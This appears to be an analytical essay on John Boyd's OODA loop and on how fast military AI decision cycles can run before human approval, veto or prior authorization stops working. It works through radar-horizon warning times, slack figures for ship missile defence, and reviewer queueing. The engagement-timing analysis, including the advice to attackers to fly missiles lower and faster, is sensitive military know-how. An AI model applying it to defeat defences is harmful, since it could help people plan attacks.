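# Machine-speed OODA loops: how to define them and where human-paced military decisions end

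## The OODA loop and the human place in it

The OODA loop is a model of decision-making in conflict. The letters stand for observe, orient, decide and act. A combatant looks at the situation, makes sense of it, chooses a course, carries it out, and then looks again at what has changed. John Boyd (1927–1997), a fighter pilot and colonel in the United States Air Force, developed the idea in a series of briefings between 1976 and 1996. Western armed forces adopted it in their doctrine, and business consultants and sports instructors later borrowed it.

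Boyd was thinking about people, but more recent writers apply the loop to machines. *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making* (Raska, 2025) describes artificial intelligence and autonomous systems that go through all four steps at "machine speed", often too quickly for human thought to keep up. A person who has to control such a weapon may then have no time to do so. Whether that happens depends on which loop is being timed and what the person has to do inside it, and the term "machine speed" doesn't specify either.

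### Where the loop came from

Boyd joined the Air Force in 1951, flew briefly in Korea at the end of the war, and then spent six years teaching and studying air tactics at the Fighter Weapons School. Grant Hammond, who edited Boyd's briefings for publication as *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018), credits him with much of the Energy-Maneuverability theory, a mathematical method for comparing what fighters can do at each speed, altitude and g-force.

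Boyd seems to have started on the loop because of a result that theory had failed to predict. *Snowmobiles and Grand Ideals* (Brown and Osinga, 2025), a volume of transcripts and commentary, describes a competition between two prototype fighters that the energy diagrams had predicted would be close. The YF-16 won by a wide margin because it could switch from one manoeuvre to another more quickly, and Boyd inferred that a pilot wins by changing the situation faster than the opponent can adjust to it. According to Robinson's *The Korean War and the OODA Loop*, when an Army critic repeated the popular story that the loop came from the Korean War, Boyd wrote back "No" and named the prototype tests.

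Boyd gave briefings on his ideas over twenty years, and for most of that time he did not define "OODA loop". A table from Slightly East of New (2010), a website devoted to his ideas, starts with 24 slides on air combat in August 1976, reaches 185 slides in *Patterns of Conflict*, a survey of warfare from Sun Tzu onwards, and ends with four slides in January 1996. Chet Richards, who turned Boyd's pencil draft of the loop into a computer graphic, went through the 319 slides that preceded the last briefing. He reports in *Deconstructing The Essence of Winning and Losing* (Slightly East of New, 2025) that "OODA loop" stands by itself on only five pages, none of which defines it, and that elsewhere it nearly always follows the word "inside". Boyd still described the loop as one step after another as late as 1989, according to *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop* (Slightly East of New).

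Two versions of the OODA loop are in circulation. One is the four-step sequence, usually shown as a circle, which Brown and Osinga point out Boyd never drew. The other is the much more complex diagram from his last years.

### One pass through the loop, in a cockpit

Boyd's best-known illustration was the American F-86 Sabre against the Soviet-built MiG-15 over Korea. A Sabre pilot might see a MiG crossing ahead of him. He *observes* it through a bubble canopy with a good all-round view, and he also takes in a radio call and the feel of his own aircraft. He *orients* by judging, mostly from training and earlier fights, whether the MiG is turning to attack or running for home and whether he is fast enough to follow. He *decides* to reverse his turn, or to do nothing yet and keep looking. Then he *acts*. The Sabre's hydraulic controls, which Boyd compared to power steering in a car, let him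 roll the aircraft quickly. The pilot observes the MiG's response, and the loop starts again.

Air University's corrected print of Boyd's diagram puts "hypothesis" beside decision and "test" beside action. The pilot is guessing that the reversal will put him behind the MiG, and he can find out whether he guessed right only from the MiG's next move.

The dogfight between the Sabre and the MiG is a good way to explain the four stages, but it is weak evidence that the quicker loop wins. American histories credited the Sabre with about ten victories for every loss, even though the MiG could out-climb and out-accelerate it. Boyd's explanation was that the Sabre's canopy and controls let American pilots complete their loops sooner. Robinson, who once repeated the ten-to-one figure in a book, now rejects it. He collects several estimates, including one of 5.8 to 1 overall but only 1.4 to 1 against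 two elite Soviet divisions, and another of between 1.1 and 1.5 to 1 overall. Some of the victories also had little to do with either pilot's decision cycle, because Sabres ambushed MiGs that were taking off or landing, and a design flaw could throw a MiG into a spin at very high speed.

### Feedback, and the weight on orientation

In Boyd's late diagram, observation feeds orientation, orientation feeds decision, and decision feeds action, but arrows also run back to observation from decision and action. Orientation has two further arrows, which Boyd labelled "implicit guidance and control". One goes back to observation, because what people expect affects what they look for. The other goes straight to action, skipping decision. Blaha, in *Interactive OODA Processes for Operational Joint Human-Machine Intelligence*, summarizes this as feedback between all stages, except that action feeds back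 directly only to observation, so the pilot learns from an action by seeing its results.

Boyd called orientation the *Schwerpunkt*, German for focal point, and the most important part of the loop, because it shapes how people observe, decide and act. His orientation box contains genetic heritage, cultural traditions, previous experience, new information, and the analysis and synthesis that combine them. Two pilots with the same view and the same reflexes can therefore interpret a fight differently, with one recognising a feint that the other misses.

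The arrow in the OODA loop that skips decision deserves more attention. Boyd's last briefing begins with practices that people must make intuitive to meet urgent and unpredictable demands. A pilot who breaks hard at the first sight of tracer fire is not deliberating, because he did most of the deciding months earlier in training. A rule in a weapon's software is like the pilot's drill in that somebody chose it beforehand, in calmer conditions. The pilot differs from the rule, though, because he may still notice that a particular fight does not fit the drill.

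Speed still mattered to Boyd. He listed rapidity with variety, harmony and initiative among the qualities he thought decisive, and he praised forces that were quicker, more irregular and harder to read than their enemies. The Pentagon nonetheless favoured a simpler reading centred on speed. *Joint Vision 2010*, a 1990s planning document cited by Brown and Osinga, promised American forces "OODA-loop dominance" through going round the four steps much faster than an opponent. Yet Blaha notes that the diagram contains nothing explicit about tempo, which is one reason to doubt that it can serve as a timetable.

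### Getting inside an opponent's loop

"Getting inside" the enemy's loop means completing your own loop faster than the enemy completes his. The military historian Martin van Creveld, whom Robinson quotes, compared the loser to a chess player who gets one move for every two his opponent makes. By the time he replies to a position, it has already changed.

Suppose each side needs ten seconds for a full cycle. One side can make two moves for each of the enemy's by cutting its own cycle to five seconds. It can gain the same advantage by using jamming, deception and surprise to slow the enemy's cycle to twenty. Boyd wanted a combatant to do both at once, compressing his own time and stretching out the adversary's.

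Boyd also seems to have thought that getting inside an adversary's cycle meant more than having a faster tempo. Early in *Patterns of Conflict* he recommends a faster tempo than the adversary's "or, better yet" getting inside the adversary's cycle, and Slightly East of New's *An agile interlude* (2012) reads those words as distinguishing two things. Getting inside presumably also disrupts the adversary's orientation, so that his picture of the fight stops matching the fight and he starts to overreact or freeze. Blaha describes one way to do this, by changing the situation while the adversary is acting on it so that what he observes next makes no sense to him. This requires good timing and may or may not require a short cycle.

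Getting inside an opponent's loop depends on relative speed, so it sets no threshold in seconds. A headquarters that replans in two days can be inside the loop of one that needs four. Two machines that each react in a millisecond may be evenly matched. Relative tempo also describes a contest between enemies, whereas a person supervising a weapon has to keep up with their own machine. If the target is an incoming missile, its flight time also limits the supervisor, however slowly the people who launched it make decisions.

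### Loops inside loops

A military force runs many OODA loops at once, with smaller loops inside larger ones. In *Analysis of OODA Loop based on Adversarial for Complex Game Environments*, a simulation study of tank-on-tank combat, Lu, Ma and Wang (2022) give the fire-control loop of a close-range weapon as the smallest case, which sits inside loops at the level of the whole unit. Inner loops take less time than outer ones, and the length of each depends on the size of the force, the area it covers and the style of fighting.

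A warship under missile attack is involved in three nested loops. In the innermost, the radar on its close-range gun measures where the missile is, a computer corrects the aim, the gun fires, and the radar measures again, all in a fraction of a second. The next loop is the defence of the ship, in which the crew work out what is approaching, choose between guns, missiles and decoys, and check whether the threat has gone. This takes perhaps tens of seconds to some minutes. The outermost loop is the campaign, in which a commander decides over days or weeks whether the ship should be in those waters at all. These durations are rough orders of magnitude, but the outermost loop takes roughly a million times as long as the innermost.

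Nobody corrects the gun's aim by hand between rounds, and few people would call that a loss of human control if the captain chose to switch the gun on. Anyone asking whether "the loop" has become too fast for people therefore has to say which loop. Speeding up the gun does not help a campaign in which the commander needs a day to decide, but it can still hurt that campaign. If the gun shoots down a friendly aircraft in two seconds, the commander has to deal with a crisis that may last for weeks.

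Major J. P. Storr, one of the critics whom Brown and Osinga discuss, denies that OODA loops exist, because in real military organisations many decision processes run simultaneously at different levels. Nesting the loops partly answers this objection, since it allows for such processes. But it does not ensure that they stay synchronised, and a captain may well be acting on a campaign order that events have already made obsolete.

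### In, on and out of the loop

Three common terms describe a person's relation to a given loop, and driving a car can illustrate each. A driver is *in the loop* when the car proposes a lane change and waits for him to confirm it. He is *on the loop* when adaptive cruise control keeps the car's distance from the one ahead without his confirmation, but he can brake at any time. He is *out of the loop* when the crash sensor triggers the airbag, which inflates before he can do anything.

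For weapons, the expressions apply to an engagement, meaning the use of a weapon or a cyber effect against a particular target. A person in the loop must approve each engagement, a person on the loop can stop one, and a person out of the loop can do neither once the system is active. Official definitions depend on who selects and engages the target, rather than on how long anything takes. The same officer can, for example, be out of the loop for aiming a gun while in the loop for defending the ship.

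Weapons that act without a human in the loop are often fast, but they don't have to be. A sea mine can lie on the bottom for months and then explode under a ship without anyone's consent. Fast computation doesn't necessarily remove the human either, since a fire-control computer that works out where to aim in a few milliseconds may then wait an hour for an officer to press the button.

### Approval, veto and prior authorization

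The human role can take three forms. One is *approval*, in which the system engages only if a person decides that it should. If the officer is slow, distracted or dead, the weapon does not fire. The time he takes to decide lengthens the cycle, and the enemy may use that time.

A *veto* is a human decision that stops an engagement the system would otherwise carry out. The system fires by default, so an officer who does nothing has in effect consented. The cycle can run at the machine's speed unless the designers build in a pause for him. But he has to notice what the machine is about to do, judge it and stop it before it fires.

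*Prior authorization* consists of the limits and permissions that people set before the engagement begins, such as which kinds of target the system may attack, in what area and until when. The airbag works this way, since engineers decided years earlier how hard a crash should set it off. Prior authorization takes no time within the cycle, but speed still matters in the outer loop, where people revise the limits. They had to guess at the circumstances when they set the limits, and if they guessed badly, they need to find out and change them before the system acts on them again, perhaps many times.

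Commanders can combine these. A captain might authorise automatic fire, subject to his veto, against anything that approaches from one direction above a certain speed, and require approval everywhere else.

Boyd's emphasis on orientation matters for both approval and veto. Raska expects artificial intelligence to take over much of the observing and orienting by fusing sensor data and recognizing patterns, and warns that this may displace human judgment. An officer who receives a marked target and a yes-or-no prompt still formally makes the decision, but he has had little part in orientation, the stage Boyd thought mattered most. If he has time to press a button but not to make sense of what he is looking at, the arrangement meets the definition of approval but involves little human judgment.

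Asking how fast a machine can go before human control fails therefore raises three questions: when does a cycle become too fast for a person to approve an engagement, when does it become too fast for a person to veto one, and when does it become too fast for limits set in advance to constrain it? The speeds may differ, and the questions may not even concern the same loop.

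## What "machine speed" is used to mean, and why it is rarely defined

The defence press was using "machine speed" by 2020. That year Lieutenant General Michael Groen, head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, compared staffs who plan by traditional methods against an enemy with AI to the cavalry who charged machine guns in 1914. Breaking Defense (2020) described this as "pitting human brainpower against machine speed", though the wording seems to be the reporter's rather than Groen's. The phrase has since become a stock title. Modern War Institute's *The Autonomy Papers* (2026) includes Jesse Crifasi's essay "Targeting at Machine Speed", and Prosthetic Gods has a podcast episode with the same title.

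Military writers use "machine speed" to mean at least five things: fast computation, a large number of targets per day, shorter planning, the absence of human approval, and acting before the enemy does. These often occur together, which is probably why few writers separate them, but a system can have one without the others.

### Five meanings

The most literal meaning of "machine speed" is fast computation. In *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality*, Watson (2026) describes systems that "fuse data, prioritize targets, and recommend courses of action at machine speed". She imagines a crisis in the western Pacific in which software detects unusual fleet movements, repositions missile defences and draws up options for a counterstrike. Political leaders receive a brief with confidence scores "within minutes". Even if they then debated it for an hour, the software would have been just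 as fast. Watson also describes targeting cycles that shrink from hours to minutes, or from minutes to seconds. An hour is 3,600 times as long as a second, so even this one meaning covers systems with very little in common.

Some writers measure machine speed against human thought. Lacey (2026), in *Humanity's Last Order*, suggests that artificial general intelligence, AI that could do most human intellectual work, could push war "beyond human cognitive speed". But the speed of human thought depends on the task. A person can notice a flash in a fraction of a second but may need a day to make sense of an intelligence file.

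Other writers have the number of targets in mind. According to War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, Palantir's Maven Smart System helped the United States generate and prioritize targets in its 2026 war with Iran "at a pace inconceivable even just five years ago". The author asks what will happen to human decisions as AI compresses the kill chain, the series of steps from finding a target to striking it, "towards machine speed". A high pace in this sense means that the process produces many targets, however long each one takes.

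The Cipher Brief's *Futuristic Targeting Is Already Here* repeats reports that the Israeli military went from identifying 10 targets in ten days to identifying 100. The higher rate averages one target every two hours and 24 minutes, which is not fast for a computer. The average also does not show how long any one target took, because analysts can work on many at once.

The Cipher Brief's essay on Ukraine, *Human vs. Machine*, mentions two pressures on the people who approve strikes. There may be more targets than an operator can review, and an engagement may move faster than an operator can react. Adding operators can help with the first problem but not the second, because the engagement would end before any of them reacted.

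The software company Onebrief offers shorter planning, and its *In modern conflict, speed wins. AI will help America win that race* promises commanders "planning, testing, and executing at superhuman speeds". A 2025 trial at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, described in War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff*, gives some idea of the possible gain. An AI system produced courses of action in less than a minute, and evaluators rated 97 percent of its solutions viable, meaning they could work within limits such as fuel and available forces. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and evaluators rated 48 percent of their solutions viable. However, the vendor had cleaned and translated the data beforehand, the trial lasted only two weeks, and one operator called the output an "80 percent solution" that experienced planners still had to finish.

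Quick planning doesn't imply quick or unsupervised shooting. A plan written in a minute may be for an operation next week, with an officer approving every strike. Agent Network, a system the Pentagon launched in June 2026, turns intelligence into options for commanders within seconds, but people select the targets.

Another meaning of "machine speed" is that no human has to approve the decision. *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, argues that as long as a person sits at the "decide" step, "the cycle runs at human speed", however much AI helps that person. By this definition, a sea mine operates at machine speed however long it waits, but a fire-control computer that needs an officer's approval does not.

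In *Untying the OODA Loop*, White (2026) thinks the loop is turning into a straight line called "predict-act". In this account, software first merges observing and orienting into a single step of recognition. Eventually it forecasts an event and acts as soon as its confidence passes a set threshold, with no human input at that moment. The trigger is a confidence score, which measures certainty and not time, so a system with a high threshold might wait hours before acting.

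Other texts use the phrase while keeping a human involved in the decision. *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence*, from the Institute for National Strategic Studies at the US National Defense University, calls for command systems that allow "exercising human authority at machine speed". A short piece of fiction in Military Strategy Magazine places an officer between "machine-speed logic" and its human consequences, with 30 seconds to act, which may be too little time for a good decision but still gives the officer a role.

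The last of the five meanings is relative, with machine speed meaning faster than the adversary. An article in War on the Rocks claims that all modern militaries want to build and fight with kill webs, networks that connect many sensors to many weapons, "at machine speed faster than their adversaries". The Atlantic Council's *Fighting a land war in the digital age* gives the example of a Ukrainian drone that spots a Russian gun. Ukraine's GIS ARTA software checks the image against other intelligence and produces a firing solution "within minutes", perhaps before the Russian crew knows it has been seen. A few minutes is slow for a computer but may well be fast enough against that crew. If both sides have equally fast computers, neither has machine speed in this sense.

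"Hyperwar" is no more precise. John Allen, a retired Marine general, and Amir Husain, a technology entrepreneur, popularised the word in 2017 for conflict in which people make almost none of the decisions in the OODA loop. They also meant that decisions would be very quick and that a great many actions would happen at once, so the word combines human approval, speed and scale. General John Murray of Army Futures Command preferred "hyperactive battlefield", which describes the conditions around a weapon more than the weapon itself. The National Interest's *How AI Will Help America's Warriors Win Tomorrow's Wars* explains the term as a chaotic mix of variables that need instant analysis.

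Loose usage does the most harm when a writer takes evidence for one meaning as support for another. The Nellis trial, for instance, doesn't show that an officer has no time to approve strikes. The War on the Rocks article on Maven argues that Western militaries can't keep their current standard of human oversight if they adopt AI targeting at machine speed. That may be right, but as far as the pressure comes from the number of targets, a commander can ease it by adding reviewers or striking less, unlike a ship's captain, who can't slow incoming missiles.

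### Blaha's machine loop

A machine's decision cycle can be defined without mentioning speed. In 2018 Blaha proposed a "machine-OODA" loop with the same four stages and feedback arrows as Boyd's late diagram. The machine observes through its sensors and data feeds, which may carry images, sound or network messages. It orients by combining the new information with what it already has. Chip architecture replaces genetic heritage, the operating system replaces cultural traditions, and "machine intelligence" (the algorithms, learned parameters and databases the system can use) replaces previous experience.

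In the decide stage the machine selects among possible responses, which its programming and training largely determine. In the act stage it carries out its choice. Blaha expected most machine actions to stay inside the system, somewhere between the incoming data and the display a person looks at, though a machine might also steer a vehicle or refocus a camera. She was not mainly thinking of weapons, and she thought people would rarely let machines take actions known to harm humans, particularly in war.

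Blaha defines a machine-OODA loop by what a system must do to count as having one, and she means the definition to cover anything from robots to pure software. It includes no durations. She notes that bandwidth limits how quickly a machine can observe and that sensor hardware limits how often it can take a sample, but she gives no figures for either. Under this definition, a satellite service that analyses one batch of images a day and a computer that corrects a ship's gun many times a second would both have machine-OODA loops.

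Blaha also points out that a machine may make several decisions in parallel during one pass. Suppose a pass takes two seconds and produces fifty recommendations. The system averages 25 recommendations a second, but none took less than two seconds. Dividing the two seconds by the number of recommendations would give a cycle length of 0.04 seconds, which is too short by a factor of fifty.

In this scheme, the human and machine loops can run side by side and exchange messages, in which case one may have to wait for the other. Or the output of one loop can be the input of the next, as when a satellite operator knows the situation only through what the computer displays. Blaha's diagrams therefore help locate the human contribution, but they don't show whether the person has enough time to make it.

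### Why the term stays loose

"Machine speed" is rarely defined partly because military writers borrow their vocabulary from Boyd, whose loop describes how decisions are made but not how long they take. Brehmer's 2005 "DOODA" loop, which Blaha reviews, combines Boyd's stages with a model of dynamic decisions to make delays explicit. Most writers on machine speed still use Boyd's four-step version.

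A second obstacle is that writers seldom say which events start and stop the clock. In the Nellis trial, timing began after the vendor had prepared the data and ended before the planners had finished the plan, so the result would still have been "less than a minute" if preparation had taken a day. In the Ukrainian example, the time runs from the drone's detection to a firing solution, which leaves out the shell's flight and the check on whether it hit. Readers cannot compare "less than a minute" with "within minutes" when the two cover different stretches of work. Broader claims are harder still to check. *Strategic Discontinuity in AI-Enabled Warfare* (2025) describes warfare that "increasingly exceeds the temporal limits of human decision-making", but the phrase gives no duration and no start or end point.

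Armed forces also classify much of their performance data. An enemy who knew exactly how long a ship's defences need to react, for example, could plan an attack that leaves them less time. Outsiders therefore have to rely on manufacturers' claims, trials and estimates. Secrecy only partly excuses the lack of definitions, because an author can write "from first radar detection to launch of the interceptor" without disclosing how many seconds that takes.

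Vagueness is also useful to people with something to sell. Scale AI supplies AI to the military, and its *Agentic Warfare* warns against entering "a machine-speed fight with a dial-up mindset". Onebrief agrees with the Pentagon that "speed wins" and recommends the kind of software it makes. Such warnings can make readers feel behind without giving a number. In The Blaze's *How the military is computing the killing chain*, a commentator says Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI memos reflect a fear of an "algorithm gap", like the Cold War fear of a "missile gap". The comparison is apt, because the missile gap was a false claim about relative strength that helped to justify spending. That history is a reason to ask for measurements, though it doesn't show that today's claims are false.

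The same looseness helps the case for delegating decisions to machines. The Cipher Brief's opinion writer is correct that a person who must approve every action adds time to every cycle, but how much this matters depends on how long the rest of the cycle takes. If the machine's steps take ten minutes and the officer takes twenty seconds, removing the officer shortens the cycle by about 3 percent. If the machine's steps take half a second, removing the officer shortens it by about 98 percent. The argument for delegation is far stronger in the second case, and someone who says only that people are slower than machines hasn't specified which case applies.

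Some people use the phrase while defending human authority, rather than to argue for a budget or autonomous weapons. INSS's *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare Part 2* uses it but rejects handing the point of decision to machines, because the gain in synchronization would reduce accountability for the use of force. The loose term probably survives because it suits people who disagree with each other, as well as those who haven't thought about which time interval they mean.

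### Whether speed is the right measure

Major Michael Brodka, a US Army intelligence officer, published "By Algorithm or Order" in the Army's journal *Military Review* in July 2026. According to the show notes of Prosthetic Gods, he argues that the Army's targeting doctrine runs at a human pace while China and Russia pursue AI-enabled warfare at machine speed. He calls the difference a "velocity gap". To close it, he wants the Army to change its doctrine, organisation and training so that it can use lethal autonomous weapons with a human on the loop.

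Brodka's argument gives the Army a good reason to time its own procedures. If a target moves every ten minutes and approval takes twenty, better missiles won't help. But measuring a velocity gap requires timing both sides between the same two events, and an adversary may not be able to field what it is pursuing. Brodka's remedy also keeps a human veto, so even if he is right about the gap, it doesn't follow that people should leave the loop. The veto would have to work at the new pace, and showing that it can requires separate evidence.

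Daniels (2021), in *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, accepts that a consistent advantage in speed could be decisive but thinks the OODA framing gives speed too much weight. Commanders who talk of outpacing the enemy's loop may assume that the enemy reasons as they do and has the same information. They may also miss the best moment to act because they are hurrying. A force can complete its own loop so quickly that its actions no longer relate to what the adversary is doing, as when a pilot makes a second feint before his opponent has noticed the first. Daniels would rather judge AI by the quality of decisions and by how well people and machines perform together.

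There are also practical reasons for this. Daniels noted in 2021 that image-recognition software works poorly outside the conditions it was trained for, though newer systems may have reduced this limitation. A more lasting problem is that an enemy can hide or falsify information, and a force that acts quickly has less time to discover the deception. Daniels also cites a 2020 RAND wargame in which the speed of machine decisions led to quicker escalation, and machines responded less well than people might to signals that the other side wanted to de-escalate. Planners can use a wargame to find a mechanism they had overlooked, but not to estimate how often it would operate in a real crisis.

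These objections show that a faster decision is not necessarily a better one, but a force can still be too slow. If a missile will hit in thirty seconds, an excellent decision that takes forty is useless. If it will hit in five minutes, cutting the decision from forty seconds to ten may achieve little, and the crew might do better to spend the time checking that the missile isn't an airliner. In such cases the defenders have a deadline, and once they can meet it, Daniels's concern with quality seems the better guide. Extra speed may stay useful for longer against an opponent who keeps changing the situation, and this is where Brodka's worry has most force.

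Watson's position lies between the two. She believes that military advantage is moving towards whoever can "decide faster without losing control", so tempo is central to her account. But she also wants forces to regulate tempo, because acceleration that makes a strike more efficient can leave political leaders less time to signal, reconsider and correct a mistake. A measure of speed alone would capture the gain in efficiency but not this risk.

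James Johnson, a scholar of AI and nuclear deterrence, draws on Boyd's emphasis on orientation. He doubts that machine learning can replace the human part of command decisions, and he argues that the spread of AI through all levels of war makes human involvement more important. He thinks confining automation to tactical decisions would do little to contain its effects on strategy. His argument is conceptual and not based on testing a system, so it can't show how well a given machine orients. It does count against giving machines the fast inner loops and people the slow outer ones, because the outer loops have to deal with the results of the inner ones. Pfaff (2026) also draws on Boyd in *From Reliability to Fit*, calling for "cognitive fit" within teams of people and machines, and for more attention to how they adapt during operations than to the reliability of the model alone.

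White accepts that some threats will leave no time for a person to intervene, and says commanders should prepare by testing the algorithms under stress, setting strict confidence thresholds and installing automatic circuit-breakers that halt the system. People then exercise their judgment when they authorize the system in advance, while they have time to think. White also warns that predictive software can be deceived and misses rare surprises. A high threshold is weak protection against either problem, because a well-made decoy can produce a high confidence score.

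## How to time a decision cycle

Anyone who times a decision cycle has to choose one event to start the clock and another to stop it. For a warship defending itself against a missile, the clock could start when the enemy launches it, when it comes over the horizon, when the ship's radar detects it, or when an officer sees its symbol on a screen. Many seconds may pass between these events, and a manufacturer who wants to advertise a short cycle will prefer to start the clock late.

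The most useful point to start timing is first detection, when a sensor first records a signal that turns out to be the target. Before then, neither the crew nor the software has anything to work on. Starting when the target appears on the officer's screen would leave out every delay between the radar and the screen, all of which reduce the time the officer has to decide.

The clock stops at the last moment when acting still works. If a ship fires an interceptor, a missile that destroys other missiles, the interceptor must reach its target far enough away to protect the ship. In *Ship Self-Defense Against Air Threats* (1993), Ousborne warned that slow interceptors lead to very short-range intercepts, after which debris may still hit the ship. The deadline therefore comes a little before the incoming missile would hit the ship.

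### Window, machine time and slack

The time between those two events is the decision window, W. The machine's own steps take up part of it. The system has to track the object, classify it, aim and launch, and then the interceptor has to fly to the target. Together these steps make up the machine time, M. Whatever remains is the slack, S:

S = W − M

Slack (S) is the most time a person can take without making the defence fail. If S is 20 seconds, an approval that takes 25 seconds comes too late. If S is negative, the machine would be too late even without waiting for a person.

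The interceptor's flight belongs in M because W runs until the intercept. If an analyst instead ends W at the last useful launch, W already excludes the flight, and including it in M would subtract it twice. Steps that can run while the officer is thinking, such as turning the launcher towards the target, don't belong in M because they don't reduce the time he has to decide.

Published figures often measure a different interval from M. Ousborne defines reaction time as the time from detection to missile launch, which includes any time the operators take and excludes the interceptor's flight. If a ship's reaction time is ten seconds and the officer uses four of them, M is six seconds plus the flight time. Using ten seconds for M in the formula would give the wrong slack.

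The decision cycle can also end slightly after the window closes, because it ends only when the ship has observed the result. A crew that hits a missile at the last useful moment will learn whether the shot worked a second or two later, after the window has closed.

### How much warning the horizon allows

Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth hides a missile that flies just above the sea until it is fairly close. A common approximation for the distance at which it appears is

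d = 4.12(√h₁ + √h₂)

where d is in kilometres, h₁ is the height of the radar in metres and h₂ is the height of the missile in metres. Each square root gives the distance from one of the two to the horizon, and the missile comes into view when the two distances add up to the gap between them.

The 4.12 comes from the formula for the distance to the horizon, which is about √(2Rh) from a height h, where R is the Earth's radius. The atmosphere bends radar waves slightly downwards, so they reach somewhat further than a straight line would. RF Cafe's *Radar Horizon / Line of Sight* explains that engineers usually allow for this by using 4/3 of the Earth's real radius. Setting R to 4/3 of 6,371 kilometres, with h in metres, gives a distance of 4.12√h kilometres.

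A ship's radar 20 metres above the sea has its horizon at about 18.4 kilometres. It can detect a missile flying at 5 metres up to 9.2 kilometres beyond that, or about 27.6 kilometres away. At 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, the missile would hit the ship about 92 seconds later. At 900 metres per second, it would take 31 seconds.

A taller mast helps only modestly. Using the same formula, the engineering site RF Essentials calculates a horizon of 31.8 kilometres for an antenna at 30 metres, which gives the ship less than five more seconds against the faster missile. An attacker can cancel most of that gain by flying the missile at 2 metres instead of 5. Putting the radar on an aircraft helps much more. From 3,000 metres up, the horizon for the same missile would be about 235 kilometres away, although the aircraft would still have to distinguish the missile from the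 waves and pass the detection to the ship.

In *Using Kill-Chain Analysis to Develop Surface Ship CONOPs*, Smith (2010) used timelines of this kind to compare eighteen anti-ship cruise missiles. For each missile, he calculated how many times a generic ship with defences similar to those of an American Arleigh Burke destroyer could engage it on the way in, and used that number to estimate the missile's chance of getting through. He advised attackers to fly missiles lower and faster and to add electronic measures against the defences. His estimates depend on probabilities he assumed, and he did not check them with live firings. The advice on height and speed agrees with the geometry, since a lower missile appears later and a faster one covers the remaining distance sooner.

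Under standard conditions, the radar can first detect the missile when it crosses the horizon, but detection may take longer. Ousborne notes that missiles with a small radar cross-section, which reflect little of the radar's energy, are hard to detect near land, where reflections from the shore clutter the picture. Humid air just above the sea can carry radar waves past the normal horizon, but it can also create gaps at closer ranges where the radar loses a target it would normally detect. If the ship first detects the missile at 5 kilometres, the missile would hit about 17 seconds later at the lower speed and 5.6 seconds later at the higher one.

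### From warning to slack

To calculate slack from these warning times, we assume that an intercept less than one kilometre from the ship comes too late. We also assume that the system needs two seconds to track the missile (three radar looks, one second apart), one second to classify it, and two seconds to aim and launch. The interceptor averages 500 metres per second, so it takes two more seconds to travel one kilometre from the ship. These times add up to an M of seven seconds. The numbers are rounded for illustration and do not describe any real weapon.

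| First detection | Missile speed | Time to impact | Window W | Machine time M | Slack S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27.6 km | 300 m/s | 92 s | 89 s | 7 s | 82 s |
| 27.6 km | 900 m/s | 31 s | 30 s | 7 s | 23 s |
| 5 km | 300 m/s | 17 s | 13 s | 7 s | 6 s |
| 5 km | 900 m/s | 5.6 s | 4.4 s | 7 s | −2.6 s |

Tripling the missile's speed cuts the window to a third but cuts the slack even more, from 82 seconds to 23, because the machine takes seven seconds in either case. In the last row, the defence fails even if no officer has to approve it, so that ship needs earlier detection or faster equipment.

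The slack also depends on how many shots the crew wants time for. The table allows for one shot at the last useful moment, but a sensible captain would want time for a second if the first missed. Take the faster missile, detected at 27.6 kilometres, and suppose one approval covers both shots. After the first intercept attempt, the ship needs perhaps three seconds to see whether it worked, two to aim and launch again, and two for the second interceptor's flight. The missile covers 6.3 kilometres in those seven seconds, so the first attempt must happen at least 7.3 kilometres out. That shortens the window to 22.6 seconds. It also lengthens the first interceptor's flight to 14.6 seconds, which raises M to 19.6 seconds and cuts the officer's slack from 23 seconds to three.

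An interceptor that averaged 1,000 metres per second would bring the slack back up to about 12 seconds, because it would reach the target sooner and the ship could make its first attempt a little later. The faster rocket would give the person nine more seconds without any change to the software. Ousborne makes a similar point about the whole ship when he argues that improving only one element of the defence is inadequate.

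Slack is the time available, which designers might not give to anyone. In the table's first row, the officer could have up to 82 seconds. But a system that fires as soon as it is ready will launch five seconds after detection, and if it shows the officer the target only after classifying it, he has two seconds to veto the launch. The designers could make the system wait longer without losing the ship. Anyone who claims that the threat leaves no time for a veto should therefore report the slack as well as the time the system normally takes to fire.

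When the slack is too short, people can still make decisions before the clock starts. Ousborne wanted operators to tailor the system to the threat through "preestablished doctrine" rather than react in real time. Such prior authorization uses none of S. How much slack a person needs to approve or stop an engagement depends on what they have to judge.

### Many targets at once

Latency is how long one decision takes, and throughput is how many decisions are made in a given time. Ten people who each take five minutes per target can review 120 targets an hour, but nobody gets an answer in less than five minutes.

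Let λ be the average number of targets that arrive per minute, r the minutes that one review takes, and c the number of reviewers. The team can keep up only if

λr ≤ c

The left-hand side is the number of reviewers the work would keep busy. If 40 targets arrive each hour and a review takes three minutes, λr is 2, and two reviewers can just keep up. If the rate rises to 60 an hour, the same two people finish only 40, and the backlog grows by 20 every hour unless they skip targets or shorten their reviews. Requiring two people to examine each target doubles the left-hand side.

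Queues form well before reviewers are fully occupied, because targets arrive at uneven intervals and some reviews take longer than others. Two reviewers with exactly enough work to fill their time would keep up only if both the intervals and the review times were constant. Suppose one reviewer takes a minute per target on average, and arrivals and review times vary at random. In the standard queueing model, the average wait before review is one minute when the reviewer is busy half the time and nine minutes when he is busy 90 percent of the time. In the second case, a commander who accurately reports an average review time of one minute would leave out most of the ten minutes that the average target spends in the process.

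Averages are even less useful in a short attack. Suppose eight of the faster missiles come over the horizon together, and the officers have the 23 seconds of slack from the table. If each review takes ten seconds, all eight would take up only about 2 percent of one officer's hour. But one officer can finish only two in time, so the ship needs four officers. If each review takes 25 seconds, no number of officers is enough, because none of them could finish a review in time.

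Saturation occurs when more targets arrive than the available people can judge in time. Splitting a long review among several people may shorten it, but they then need time to combine their answers.

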